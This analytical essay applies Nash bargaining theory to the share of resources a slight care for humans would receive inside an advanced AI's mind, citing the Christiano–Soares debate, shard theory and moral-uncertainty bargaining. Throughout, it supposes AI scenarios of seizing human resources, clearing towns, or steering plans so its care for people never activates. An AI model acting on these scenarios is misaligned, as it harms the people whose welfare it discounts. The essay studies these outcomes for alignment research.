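# The bargaining power of a weak care for humans inside an AI's mind

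## The question and the Nash bargaining formula

An advanced AI might end up with many values, possibly including a slight care for the humans who already exist. How far that care would affect what the AI does depends on how the AI settles conflicts among its values. One way to model this is with bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that deals with parties who can all gain by cooperating but disagree about how to divide the gains. Economists developed it for buyers and sellers, unions and firms, and governments, and philosophers have since applied it to a single person torn between several moral theories. Applied to an AI, the model treats each value as a party with its own ranking of outcomes. The share of the AI's resources that goes to human welfare is then whatever the care for humans would get in the resulting agreement.

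The question came up in 2023, in the comments under "Cosmopolitan values don't come free", a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares argued that broad concern for all kinds of beings is part of the human inheritance, and that an AI would not acquire it automatically. Paul Christiano, who also works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), agreed. But he thought Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky were giving a stronger impression, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all just to use their atoms, and he objected to that.

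Christiano used "kindness" narrowly to mean caring about what existing weak agents want, and acting on it. He suggested measuring it by the fraction of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weak agents get what they want, or by how heavily the agent weighs that part of its preferences against the rest. To the extent that the agent resembles an economy of subagents, another measure is the fraction of them that are kind, "or were kind pre-bargain". He was concerned only with tiny amounts of kindness. He argued that humans would collectively give well over a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weak agents, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him to think it 90% likely that an AI would give less than a trillionth.

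Christiano expects at least a little kindness mainly because a mind can have many separate preferences. The more it has, and the less they depend on one another, the more likely it is that at least one is kind. If each of n preferences had an independent probability q of being kind, the probability that at least one was kind would be 1 − (1 − q)^n. For a million preferences with a one-in-a-million chance each, that is about 63%. Christiano added that selection pressure against such small amounts of kindness is close to nil, and that human minds, our only example of smart minds, contain some kindness.

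The argument depends mostly on the independence assumption. A single training process shapes all of an AI's preferences, and whatever stops one of them from being kind may well stop the others too. Yudkowsky's objection, as Christiano reported it, was that human kindness grew out of a long list of accidents, such as the need to trade favours and a limited ability to keep track of kin. Christiano thought the list helped his own side, because if ten unrelated things each push a mind towards kindness, something will probably push other minds towards it too. He took more seriously the objection that evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly dumb, while developers go on training an AI as it gets smart, and that training could remove a kindness which got in the way. He doubted that this would happen unless kindness was a real handicap in training. He concluded that arguments of this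 sort might bring the probability of a little kindness down to 50% or somewhat lower, but not to nearly zero. Soares also doubted that an AI would spend a tiny share of its resources on anything humans would recognise as help.

If Christiano is right and one subagent in a million is kind, human welfare could still get more or less than a millionth of the AI's resources, depending partly on what each side can get without an agreement. If the other 999,999 subagents can get nearly everything they want without the kind one's agreement, they have little reason to concede a millionth. If the kind subagent has something secure to fall back on, it could get more than a millionth.

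To see which things, we can reduce the mind to two components. The care component, K, is the weak care for existing humans, and the dominant component, S, is everything else the AI wants, treated as one party. Values may not be the kind of thing that can bargain at all, but stating the formula first shows what that doubt would have to be about.

### What the parties have without an agreement

In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, Muthoo (2000) defines a bargaining situation as one in which the parties share an interest in cooperating but have conflicting interests over the terms. In his example, Aruna would sell her house for as little as £50,000, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. A sale makes them £20,000 better off in total, and the price determines how much each gets. If they are equally patient, Muthoo expects them to settle on £60,000.

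The price changes if Aruna and Mohan each have something to fall back on. Suppose that if the housing market picks up while they haggle, Aruna would sell to someone else at a profit of £3,000, and Mohan would find another house and come out £7,000 ahead. Those profits total £10,000, so their own deal adds only another £10,000. Splitting that addition evenly puts the price at £58,000. Aruna gets £2,000 less than in the first version, even though she haggles just as well, because Mohan now has the better fallback.

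The pair (£3,000, £7,000) is the disagreement point. It gives each party's fallback payoff, which is what that party gets if they reach no agreement. The surplus is the amount agreement adds to their combined payoff. Here it is £10,000, because agreement raises the total from £10,000 to £20,000.

### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave this a general form. A bargaining problem consists of a set of feasible payoff pairs and a disagreement point d, with at least one feasible pair that both parties prefer to d. The set is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members, because the parties can always agree to use a lottery between two outcomes. Nash looked for a rule that picks one pair from every such problem. His conditions on the rule amount to four axioms:

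- Pareto optimality: the rule never picks an outcome if another feasible outcome is better for both parties.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties gain the same amount.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit in which one party's utility is measured does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: striking out options that the parties would not have agreed on anyway leaves the agreement as it was.

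Only one rule meets all four. It picks the feasible pair with the largest product of gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

The proof starts by setting both fallbacks to zero and rescaling the utilities so that the pair with the largest product becomes (1, 1), which scale invariance permits. No feasible pair can now add up to more than 2. If one did, convexity would make every mixture of it with (1, 1) feasible, and a mixture close enough to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. So the feasible set fits inside a larger symmetric set with its edge on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In that larger set, (1, 1) is the only solution that satisfies symmetry and Pareto optimality. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, it is also the solution for the original set.

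Much of the appeal of Nash's rule for modelling a single mind is its scale invariance. Human welfare and, say, the number of theorems proved have no obvious common unit, and the rule does not need one. Two of Nash's other assumptions fit a mind less well. He interpreted symmetry as equal bargaining skill, which is an odd assumption to make about a component that is weak by hypothesis. He also considered only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent. Two values in one mind share one body and one stock of resources, so almost anything the AI does for S alone will change how K fares.

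The first of these problems has a standard repair, which is to drop symmetry. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, credit the resulting weighted solutions to Harsanyi and Selten in 1972, and a simpler derivation to Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*. The parties now settle on the feasible pair that maximises

(u_K − d_K)^α × (u_S − d_S)^(1−α)

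where α, a number between 0 and 1, is K's bargaining weight. The order of operations matters, and it is the same in recent work such as Vohra and Ray (2025), *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*: subtract what each party would have without agreement, then maximise the weighted product of what remains.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, applied the weighted solution within a single agent. The parties are the moral theories that a person finds credible, and each exponent is the person's credence in that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say explicitly that the talk of bargaining is only metaphorical. They also show that a theory can appear once with credence a + b or as two identical copies with credences a and b without changing the result, since y^a × y^b = y^(a+b). The same arithmetic helps interpret Christiano's measure. If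 a mind has N subagents with weight 1/N each, and m of them are identical and kind, those m behave like one component with weight m/N. On this reading, Christiano's pre-bargain fraction is α. This assumes that every subagent counts equally, which nobody in the exchange argued for.

### K's share

Suppose the AI has one unit of resources to divide, and each component's payoff equals the amount it gets. (These are linear payoffs: twice the resources, twice the payoff.) K gets x and S gets 1 − x. Maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising its logarithm,

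α ln(x − d_K) + (1 − α) ln(1 − x − d_S).

At the maximum the derivative is zero, so

α / (x − d_K) = (1 − α) / (1 − x − d_S).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in x gives

x = d_K + α(1 − d_K − d_S).

K receives its fallback payoff plus a fraction α of the surplus. S receives its own fallback plus the other 1 − α.

A second way of writing the result is better for thinking about power. The best S could possibly do is to get the whole unit, for a payoff of 1. Let ε = 1 − d_S, which is how far S falls short of that best payoff when K does not agree. Call ε K's leverage. Then

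x = (1 − α)d_K + αε.

Anbarci and Sun use a lottery to give an intuition for this version. K dictates the outcome with probability α and S with probability 1 − α, and whoever dictates must leave the other party its fallback. K gets ε when it dictates and d_K when S does, so its average payoff is the one the formula gives. Anbarci and Sun show that the weighted solution always gives each party at least as much as this lottery, and exactly as much when payoffs are linear.

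If K's fallback is zero, the first term vanishes and K's share is αε, weight times leverage. Three cases show how these two factors affect the share.

If α = 0.5 and d = (0, 0), where the first number is K's fallback and the second is S's, neither component gets anything without agreement, so the surplus is the whole unit and ε = 1. K gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. This classic even split depends on S getting nothing on its own, which is a strong assumption about the dominant component of a mind.

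If α stays at 0.5 but the disagreement point moves to (0, 0.9), S still achieves nine tenths of what it could want when the components fail to agree. Agreement adds only 0.1, which they split equally, so K gets 0.05 and S gets 0.95. K's share has fallen by a factor of ten, though its weight has not changed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt state the general point that a party that stands to gain little from agreement bargains from a stronger position. Kudoh's lecture slides, *Labor Economics B* (2025), give a milder example in which two firms divide 100 yen from a joint project and one of them could earn 60 yen without it. That firm would not be satisfied with 50 yen. If the other firm has no fallback, equal weights give the first one 80 yen.

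In the last case, d is (0, 0) again and α = 0.01. The surplus is again the whole unit, and K has full leverage because S gets nothing without it. K's share is 0.01, this time only because its weight is small.

Weight and fallback are therefore separate sources of power, and a component can be weak in either or both. With α = 0.01 and d = (0, 0.9), K gets 0.001. If K instead has a weight of one in a million, Christiano's lower bound for humans, and S falls only a millionth short of its best payoff when K does not agree, K's share is one in a trillion, the level at which Christiano and Soares were in dispute. Two people could therefore agree about how kind an AI's subagents were before the bargain and still disagree by a factor of a million about what humans would get, if they assumed different fallbacks.

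When K is weak, it gains far more from improving its own fallback than from using leverage to worsen S's by the same amount. The formula multiplies d_K by 1 − α, which is nearly 1 when α is small. With α = 0.01, guaranteeing K an extra hundredth of the resources in the event of disagreement raises its final share by 0.0099, while making S worse off by the same hundredth raises K's share by only 0.0001.

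*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) describes the main rival to Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same proportion of the largest gain it could have got. With linear payoffs and equal weights, each party again gets half the surplus, so the two rules agree. An AI that instead maximised the weighted sum αx + (1 − α)(1 − x) would give everything to S whenever α was below one half, because each bit of resources moved from K to S would increase the total. Baumann notes that theorists do not usually count maximising a sum as a bargaining solution, since it can leave a party worse off than disagreement would. The assumption that values bargain therefore matters for K, because with linear payoffs a weak care that has leverage gets something from bargaining but would get nothing if the AI maximised the weighted sum.

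### Fallbacks and outside options

The figure of 0.9 in the second case could be what S gets while the components remain in disagreement, or what S would get by breaking off the bargain for good and taking some alternative. This needs to be settled before applying the formula, and for a weak component it may matter more than anything above. Vohra and Ray distinguish the two. Disagreement payoffs come off the total before the parties divide the rest, so they always affect the result. Outside options act as constraints, which change the result only if the agreement would otherwise have given someone less than the option is worth, because a threat to leave is credible only if the party would get more by leaving than by staying. Vohra and Ray develop this mainly for groups of players who might walk away together, and credit the argument about individuals to a 1989 experimental paper by Binmore,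 Shaked and Sutton.

K's share can differ enormously between the two readings. If both fallbacks are zero and S's 0.9 is an outside option, then with α = 0.5 K would receive 0.5, but S would walk away, so K has to settle for 0.1. When the 0.9 was a fallback, K got 0.05. With α = 0.01, K receives 0.01 and S gets 0.99, which is more than S could get by leaving, so the outside option is irrelevant. K's share is then ten times what it was when the 0.9 was a fallback. In general, K gets the smaller of its weight α and its leverage ε under the outside-option reading, and their product under the fallback reading. If both are one in a million, K gets a millionth under the first reading and a trillionth under the second. Which reading fits depends on what an AI would do while its values were in conflict.

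## When a value inside a mind counts as a bargainer

Nash's formula treats K and S as parties that can each turn down an offer. Plenty of things inside a mind influence behaviour without being able to do that, and a slight care for humans might be one of them. To bargain in more than a metaphorical sense, a component has to meet four conditions:

- It ranks outcomes. The formula needs a payoff for every outcome the parties might agree on, including lotteries, and not just for situations the AI has already been in.
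- It represents what follows if it refuses. Otherwise its behaviour cannot depend on the disagreement point.
- Its refusal changes what the mind does. If S does just as well when K refuses, K's leverage is zero.
- It can keep terms. S has no reason to concede anything if K will go on obstructing S's projects afterwards.

A reflex has almost none of what a bargainer needs. It pulls a hand off a hot stove no matter what anyone offers. A habit is only a little closer. A driver who means to stop at the shop may take the usual route straight home out of habit, but promising to take that route every day next week does nothing to weaken the habit today.

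Cravings are harder to classify. A craving for a drink roughly ranks outcomes (a drink now, a drink later, no drink), and ignoring it makes the person distracted and irritable. People even make deals with themselves about it, such as finishing some work first. But the person does the reasoning behind the deal, and the craving may return just as strong after the drink. A craving also concerns only the present evening, so it provides no motive to resist if the person resolves the next morning to give up drinking and empties the cupboard. The wish to be productive next month does provide a motive to suppress the craving. In theory the longer-term motive should prevail, though many people go on drinking for years, partly because company and advertising keep renewing the craving.

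Suppose part of an AI predicts how each proposed plan would affect people, ranks the plans accordingly, and can block a plan that it ranks low. Suppose it also predicts how the rest of the system will respond if it does. This subsystem meets the first three conditions. To meet the fourth, it has to store an agreement, recognise the later situations that the agreement covers, and let plans through even when it could then gain more by blocking them.

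A slight care for humans could resemble any of the four. It is something like a reflex if the AI balks whenever a plan explicitly mentions killing people, and closer to the planning subsystem if the AI scores all its plans partly by how existing people would fare. The two AIs might seem equally kind in ordinary use, but only the second one's care could bargain for a share.

### Shards, subagents and mere reinforcement

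Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started shard theory, a research programme that tries to explain how reinforcement learning (training by reward) gives rise to values. In their account, a mind consists largely of "shards". A shard is a computation that past reinforcement has built up and that influences decisions when certain contexts activate it. In their example, a baby tastes juice, and the reward strengthens whatever the baby did just before, such as grabbing the pouch in front of it. Later the baby also learns to turn round for a pouch it remembers being behind it. By then the shard is about juice as an object in the baby's model of the world, and no longer just about a sensation.

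Several shards may be active at once. A baby that turned towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice would get neither, so learning favours a planner that settles on one course of action. Pope and Turner describe the shards as "bidding" for plans, but only in the sense that the juice shard, for example, becomes active in ways that have previously made the planner more likely to choose plans that led to juice. If bringing up a memory of juice has worked before, the shard will tend to do it again. It is no more likely to use a tactic that never came up in training than to take any other random action.

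That seriously limits K, because a shard of this kind would delay the AI's other projects to get better terms for humans only if something like holding out had been reinforced during training. Shard theory also leaves open how the planner combines bids and how much weight each gets, so it provides neither a disagreement point nor a bargaining weight.

Pope and Turner estimated that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. Yet *Shard Theory*, the Alignment Forum's reference entry on the programme, describes some shards in large networks as sophisticated enough to model as playing "negotiation games with each other". It suggests that such negotiation might explain akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement) and the way people's values change when they reflect. Critics have complained that the theory doesn't explain how thermostat-like shards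 become negotiators, and Turner has agreed that the gap is substantial. He has also pointed to evidence that a network trained to solve mazes developed several shards tied to different situations. This supports the claim that one network can have several drives, but a drive can depend on the situation without representing what would happen if it refused a bargain.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, is most interested in the gap. He argues that simple rules of thumb and agents lie on a gradual spectrum, and that low-level heuristics combine into subagents that become more goal-directed higher up the hierarchy. For instance, a person's scattered moral reactions can consolidate into something that weighs all consequences as a utilitarian would. In his 2025 work on what he calls scale-free agency, he looks for one theory that covers both the parts of a mind and groups of minds, and he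 treats goals as parties that interact strategically. On this view, K might fail the four conditions early in training and meet them later.

Others deny that a system that only learns from reinforcement can bargain. Such a learner has no beliefs about possible worlds. To find out how it evaluates one, somebody would have to present that world to it as a stream of observations, and the answer could change with the presentation. If its answers were inconsistent, nobody could ask it to reflect on them. So it cannot vote, assign utilities or strike a Nash bargain.

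This seems right about a learner on its own, but less decisive about a component of a larger mind. K does not need its own model of the world if it can respond to the outcomes that the AI's shared model predicts, including the outcome of delaying a plan. An advanced AI will certainly have such a model. It is an open question whether K uses that model for anything beyond reacting to the situation at hand, and there is no agreed test for this.

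If K fails the test, it could be left with very little. Shard theory also predicts that the more agentic shards will take control. A person's wish to be healthy can steer them away from the sweet shop, so their desire for sweets is never activated or reinforced. Similarly, if an AI's care for humans became active only when the AI was thinking about particular people, its other goals could favour plans that kept people out of view. A care that evaluated every plan would be much harder to avoid.

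### An executive, or a weighted sum

Conflicting values can each affect what a mind does without bargaining. In *Allocation among multiple selves*, Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2025) model a person as two conflicting selves, an impulsive "Hot" and a "Cold" that takes a broader view, plus an executive called "Ego" that settles their conflicts. Ego divides a budget, which could be money, time or attention, between Hot and Cold. Each then spends its share on a temptation good, such as chocolate, or on a generic good. Because they share a body, each benefits from everything the other buys. Ego has no goal of its own beyond maximising a weighted average of their payoffs.

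In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, Hot would spend 70% of the budget on the temptation good if it controlled everything, and Cold would spend 40%. Ego gives Cold between 30% and 60% of the budget. Neither self can then afford the combination it likes best, so Hot spends its whole share on the temptation good and Cold spends its whole share on the other good. Each self therefore buys more one-sidedly than it would if it were in charge, which Liu and colleagues did not expect.

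They also prove that neither self gets its ideal combination as long as the other has a weight above zero. Hot loses almost nothing from a small move away from its ideal, while Cold gains noticeably. If Ego gave Cold a weight of one in a hundred, spending on the generic good in the same example would rise from 30% to about 30.3%. But the proof assumes that each self wants at least a little of both goods. If S does not value human welfare at all, even the first bit of resources moved to K is a real loss to S.

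Under an executive, K still has to rank outcomes, but it does not have to threaten or promise anything as it would in a bargain, because the executive already counts its payoff. The spending stage also requires little sophistication. Liu and colleagues point to work in game theory and biology in which short-sighted agents that only adapt typically end up making the best response to each other. However, K depends on the executive being separate from S. Liu and colleagues note that if Ego and Cold were one self, the model would reduce to ordinary choice by Cold. Similarly, K would get nothing in an AI whose executive is S.

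An executive can also imitate a bargain. If Ego maximises the average of the logarithms of the two selves' gains over some baseline, the result is Nash's solution. Liu and colleagues show that some division of the budget produces it. So an AI could divide its resources exactly as Nash's formula prescribes even if none of its values had ever refused anything. The baseline would be whatever the executive took it to be, and K's actual ability to obstruct S would not matter.

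A fixed weighted sum replaces the separate selves with a single agent that has one utility function. A weak K gets nothing from such a sum when payoffs are linear, but it gets something when each component's payoff has diminishing returns to resources. Suppose both payoffs are the square root of resources and K's weight is one in a hundred. The sum is then largest when K gets about one ten-thousandth of the resources, which is roughly the square of its weight. With the same payoffs and weight, and zero fallbacks, Nash's rule gives K one hundredth.

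### One care for humans, or many

The two-party model also assumes that K is one component. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt showed that splitting a component into identical copies doesn't change the solution if the copies share its weight. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, has an example in which the solution does change because the parts are not identical.

In his example, a person is two thirds devoted to saving the world and one third to playing video games. The person might be in any of five kinds of world, numbered 1 to 5 by how many units time spent on saving the world achieves there. The two sides bargain in advance over how to spend the time in each world, and each gets zero if they fail to agree. If the love of games is one component that adds up play across all five worlds, Nash's solution is to spend all the time on games in worlds 1 and 2 and none in worlds 3, 4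 and 5. The games side gives up the worlds where time spent on saving the world achieves the most, in return for all the time in the worlds where it achieves the least.

But Garrabrant thinks a love of games is usually local. The person in world 5 wants to play in world 5, and gains nothing when someone plays in world 1. So he replaces the single component of weight 1/3 with five components of weight 1/15, each covering play in one world. Games now get all the time in world 1, half in world 2, a third in world 3, a quarter in world 4 and a fifth in world 5. The total weight on games is still 1/3, but total play rises from 2 units of time to about 2.28, and the effort to save the world achieves 10 units instead of 12.

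Care for humans could divide in the same way. Suppose five towns stand on sites worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to S, and the payoffs and weights match Garrabrant's example, with care for humans in place of games. An AI that cares about humans in general, and counts every town equally, would spare the two towns on the least valuable sites and clear the other three. An AI with a separate care for the people of each town would spare all of the first town and a shrinking share of the others, down to a fifth of the town on the most valuable site.

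At the low weights that matter here, splitting has a different effect. If care for humans has a total weight of one in a hundred, S gives up 1% of the value of the sites whether or not that care is split. With a single general care, S gives up only part of the least valuable site, which saves 15% of the town there. With five particular cares, S saves 3% of that town, 1.5% of the town on the next least valuable site, and so on down to 0.6%. Every town gets something, but the total saved is less than half as much. So two AIs could be equally kind by Christiano's measure but benefit quite different people.

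These results assume that a component's total weight stays fixed when it splits. If weight came from a headcount instead, a component would gain power by splitting. One kind subagent among a hundred has 1% of the weight. If it split into five subagents, each concerned with different people, they would have 5/104 of the weight, or nearly 5%. Splits on S's side would dilute K's weight in the same way. It is hard to see why the way a mind happens to divide up its concerns should matter this much, which is a reason to distrust headcounts.

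### Would a coherent mind bargain?

Even if K met all four conditions, an AI might have good reason not to settle its conflicts by Nash's rule. The standard account of rational choice under uncertainty rests on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which imply that an agent maximises expected utility. Under one of these axioms, independence, an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to the same lottery with B in place of A. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) prove that an arbitrator who follows Nash's rule must violate these axioms. They say this conflict is well known and that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same problem.

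Suppose K and S have equal weights and zero fallbacks, and one indivisible thing must go to one of them. Under Nash's rule, the arbitrator flips a coin, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.5, rather than giving the thing to either one outright. The arbitrator must therefore strictly prefer the coin flip to both of its possible results. But the expected utility of a coin flip is the average of the utilities of its two results, which cannot be higher than both, so the arbitrator cannot be maximizing expected utility.

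This would show in the AI's behaviour. Suppose it flips the coin and S wins. If it still prefers a coin flip to giving the thing to S, it will want to flip again. The same would happen if K won, so an AI that reapplied Nash's rule after every toss would never give the thing to either one.

A defender might answer that flipping the coin is fair. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, replies that much of the coin's appeal has other sources. People may care about the procedure as well as the result, a coin is an obvious way to break a tie, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. Peitler's test is to imagine flipping the coin in secret and ask whether it is still worth giving up rationality for. The test suits an AI's values rather well because K, as defined here, is about how humans fare, and knowing that the AI gave K a fair chance does nothing to satisfy it.

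Peitler and Schlag propose a different rule, which maximises the sum of the parties' proportional gains. Each party's gain is measured as a proportion of the most it could gain without leaving anyone worse off than under disagreement. Peitler also gives a version with unequal weights. With linear payoffs, the most that either K or S could gain is the whole surplus. When the weights are equal, every division of the surplus gives the same total, so the rule does not choose among them. When K's weight is below one half, S gets the entire surplus and K gets only its fallback payoff. If the coherence objection leads us to adopt this rule, K therefore keeps its fallback payoff but may lose everything it would have gained from an agreement.

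It is also unclear whether bargaining is the better rule on other grounds. In the 2019 draft of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, which is a weighted sum of what the different moral theories recommend. In the published abstract, they call it an open question which is superior.

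A fairly good reply to the coherence objection is that the bargain may happen only once and fix a policy. Peitler and Schlag's result is about an arbitrator with preferences of its own, but two components that strike a deal need not have joint preferences until the deal gives them some. Each can satisfy the axioms beforehand, and the AI can satisfy them afterwards by following the policy. If the policy is to flip one coin and abide by the result, the AI does not flip again.

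The mathematics mostly supports this. The outcome that maximises the weighted product also maximises a weighted sum, in which K's payoff has weight α/(u_K − d_K) and S's has weight (1 − α)/(u_S − d_S), with the payoffs taken at the agreed outcome. So the components could bargain once, write these weights into a single utility function, and leave the AI to maximise it from then on. If each extra bit of resources is worth less to a component than the last, the new utility function is enough to preserve K's share. If payoffs are linear, both weights equal one divided by the surplus, so the AI is indifferent among all divisions, and K keeps its share only if the policy also specifies it. This makes the fourth condition, keeping terms, crucial for S as well as for K.

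The scope of the single bargain also matters a great deal. Nash's rule can give different results depending on whether the parties bargain over each decision separately or over all of them together, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. Suppose an AI faces a hundred decisions that matter equally to S, and only one of them affects humans. K's weight is one in a hundred and both fallbacks are zero. If the components bargain over each decision separately, K gets 1% of what it wants in the one decision it cares about. If they bargain over all hundred together, K gives up its claim on the other ninety-nine and gets everything it wants in that one. A component that meets the four conditions only after the bargain is made has no part in it.

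If S could get 90% of what it wants in every decision without K's agreement, both of these shares would be a tenth as large.

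## What happens inside a mind when its values do not agree

Whether S could be 90% satisfied without K's agreement, or fully satisfied, or not at all, depends on what the AI does while the two are in conflict. When a house sale falls through, it is easy to see what each side is left with, because the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. Two values in one mind have nothing separate to fall back on. They both act through the same AI, which will do something next, even if it only stands still.

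The disagreement point is also hard to observe. Parties who bargain well nearly always agree, so an AI that resolved every conflict among its values would never show what it would have done otherwise. A firm and a union that settle every year may still have the cost of a strike in mind, because they have seen strikes elsewhere. Nobody has comparable records for the values of an advanced AI.

### Choosing a disagreement point, or finding one

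Greaves and Cotton-Barratt met this problem when they applied Nash's rule to moral theories. They saw no obvious fact about what would happen if two theories in a person's head failed to agree. So they treat the disagreement point as something to choose, and judge a choice by whether it makes bargaining theory a good guide to acting under moral uncertainty. They suggest:

- The worst point, which they call "anti-utopia": each theory gets the lowest payoff that any available option would give it. The two lowest payoffs may come from different options, so there may be no way to bring about both at once.
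- The random dictator point: each theory gets its favourite option with a probability equal to the person's credence in it.
- A fixed default, such as doing nothing, or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

With only two options, the worst point and the random dictator point lead to the same agreement. Suppose K wants the AI to preserve a forest that people live in, S wants to clear it, and K's weight is 0.001. Each component's worst result is the one the other prefers, so the worst point is (0, 0). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that Nash's rule then picks the random dictator point, so the AI preserves the forest with probability 0.001. If the components start at the random dictator point, they stay there, because any change that helped one would hurt the other.

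The two starting points can give different results when a compromise is available. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a third option gives each side 70% of what it wants. If payoffs are measured from the worst point, Nash's rule picks this compromise outright as long as each side has a weight of at least 0.3. At a weight of 0.001, K gets only a small chance of the compromise. Its expected payoff is about 0.0023 from the worst point, but only about 0.0010 from the random dictator point. In the second case, S is already guaranteed 0.999 and gets nearly all the benefit of having a compromise available.

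Options nobody would choose can move the worst point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grant-maker who gives equal credence to a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. The serious applications are for cash transfers, vegan leafleting and the eradication of a disease. A fourth applicant wants to inject rats with a huge number of randomly selected chemicals to study migraine. With the numbers in their example, Nash's rule funds the disease project if the worst point is calculated without the rat experiment, and the cash transfers if it is calculated with it. The experiment is so bad under the all-species theory that including it weakens that theory's bargaining position. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as a reason to leave out any option that is worse than another under one theory and no better under the other.

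The equivalent for an AI would be the many things it could do to humans that are far worse than ignoring them. If the worst point included those, K would start from well below zero and might concede everything to avoid them. But an AI in deadlock would have no reason to do them unless S had threatened to.

Someone trying to predict an AI can't reject a disagreement point for giving bad advice, as a philosopher can, because the AI's architecture may already determine what it does when its drives conflict. Designers might build an AI out of two subagents that have to agree on each action, and specify a default action for when they don't. The disagreement point is then whatever the default action gives each subagent. Training could also determine the disagreement point without anyone choosing it. A network whose drives conflict will stall, alternate between them, or follow the stronger one,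 and whichever it does is the fallback. If it does different things in different situations, there is no single disagreement point.

In some minds, nothing may determine what happens if the values fail to agree. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, studied bargaining problems with no disagreement outcome. He extended Nash's axioms to these problems and found that only one solution satisfies them. It chooses the agreement and the reference point together to maximize the product of gains. If K and S are dividing one unit and could also waste all of it, this puts the reference point at (0, 0). But the axioms include symmetry, so K would get half the unit however weak it was.

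### What K gets under each candidate

If K's weight is 0.001 and payoffs are linear, the earlier formula gives K its fallback plus a thousandth of the surplus.

| What the AI does without agreement | Disagreement point (K, S) | Surplus | K's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (paralysis) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.001 |
| Control passes at random, in proportion to weight | (0.001, 0.999) | 0 | 0.001 |
| The current policy continues | (0.0005, 0.9) | 0.0995 | about 0.0006 |
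| S acts alone at 99.9% efficiency | (0, 0.999) | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| S acts alone at full efficiency | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

K is equally strong in every row, and its share still ranges from a thousandth to nothing.

Paralysis looks favorable to K, but it's not very likely as a general rule. An AI that froze whenever its drives conflicted would be close to useless, and its developers would presumably train the habit out of it. They might keep the habit for important conflicts, for example by having the AI stop and ask a person.

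The zero for K in that row also needs defending. K cares about how humans fare, and humans might do quite well if the AI did nothing. Suppose a paralysed AI would leave them in control of a tenth of the resources, which S would otherwise take. The disagreement point is then (0.1, 0), and K's share is 0.1009, about a hundred times its weight. But humans might have come to depend on power stations that the AI runs for S's purposes. If a halt would leave them 0.01 worse off than they would be if the AI kept running and gave them nothing, Nash's rule has K concede everything to restart the AI. With a weight of 0.001, this happens once a halt would leave humans worse off by slightly more than a thousandth of the resources. So a veto that stops everything helps K most before humans rely on the AI.

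Random control, with K steering on some occasions and S on the rest, seems more natural for a mind whose drives become active at different times. K's chance of control need not equal its bargaining weight. In work that the economist József Sákovics coauthored, the disagreement point depends on how an open conflict between the parties would be resolved. If K would win only one such conflict in 100,000, the disagreement point is (0.00001, 0.99999). These shares add up to 1, so there is no surplus to bargain over, and K gets 0.00001 whatever its weight is. K may get even less if control changes hands often, since S could use its turns to undo most of what K did.

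If the current policy continues when bargaining fails, five sixths of K's share comes from that policy, and the bargain adds only about 0.0001. K therefore does well if the AI already treats humans better than K's weight would justify, perhaps because its developers trained it to. If the policy gave humans 0.01 and S 0.9, K would end up with slightly more than 0.01 after bargaining, which is ten times its weight.

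"Continuing" is hard to define when the AI can do something for the first time. A policy learned while running a company does not determine how to divide an asteroid. If continuing means leaving the asteroid alone, neither component gets anything from it unless they agree, and K ends up with a thousandth of it. If continuing means letting the usual planning process run, and S dominates that process, K may get nothing.

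The last two rows fit an AI in which S controls the actions and K can at most hinder S. Which row applies depends only on whether K slows S down at all. This arrangement seems to me the default for a mind in which K is one small influence among many, and it is the worst arrangement for K.

A disagreement point can also favour K so much that its low weight hardly matters. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a theory with very little credence can completely determine the outcome if disagreement would be far worse for its rival than any available option, and not much worse for itself. Suppose the two components are dividing one day's output, and their developers would switch off a deadlocked AI. S would then lose a thousand days' output, counting that day's, and K would lose nothing. Deadlock would leave S 1,000 units below its best payoff, so K, with a weight of 0.001, gets 0.001 × 1,000 =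 1 unit, the whole day's output. This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because K would get the same total if it received a thousandth of every day's output.

### Vetoes over the status quo

A policy can continue by default if each component of the mind can block changes to it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth described such minds in *Why Subagents?* (2019). His example is someone who prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushrooms to a plain one, and prefers both toppings to just one, but would not swap either topping for the other. An ordinary utility function can't describe these preferences, because someone who valued the toppings equally would swap them for a small bribe.

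A mind whose values disagree can be described as a committee in which each member vetoes any change that would make it worse off. For example, one member might want pepperoni on a pizza and the other mushrooms. Wentworth argued that for any non-circular preferences over a finite set of options, some committee like this can represent them. He thought this might explain why people seem to have many subagents that constantly negotiate with one another.

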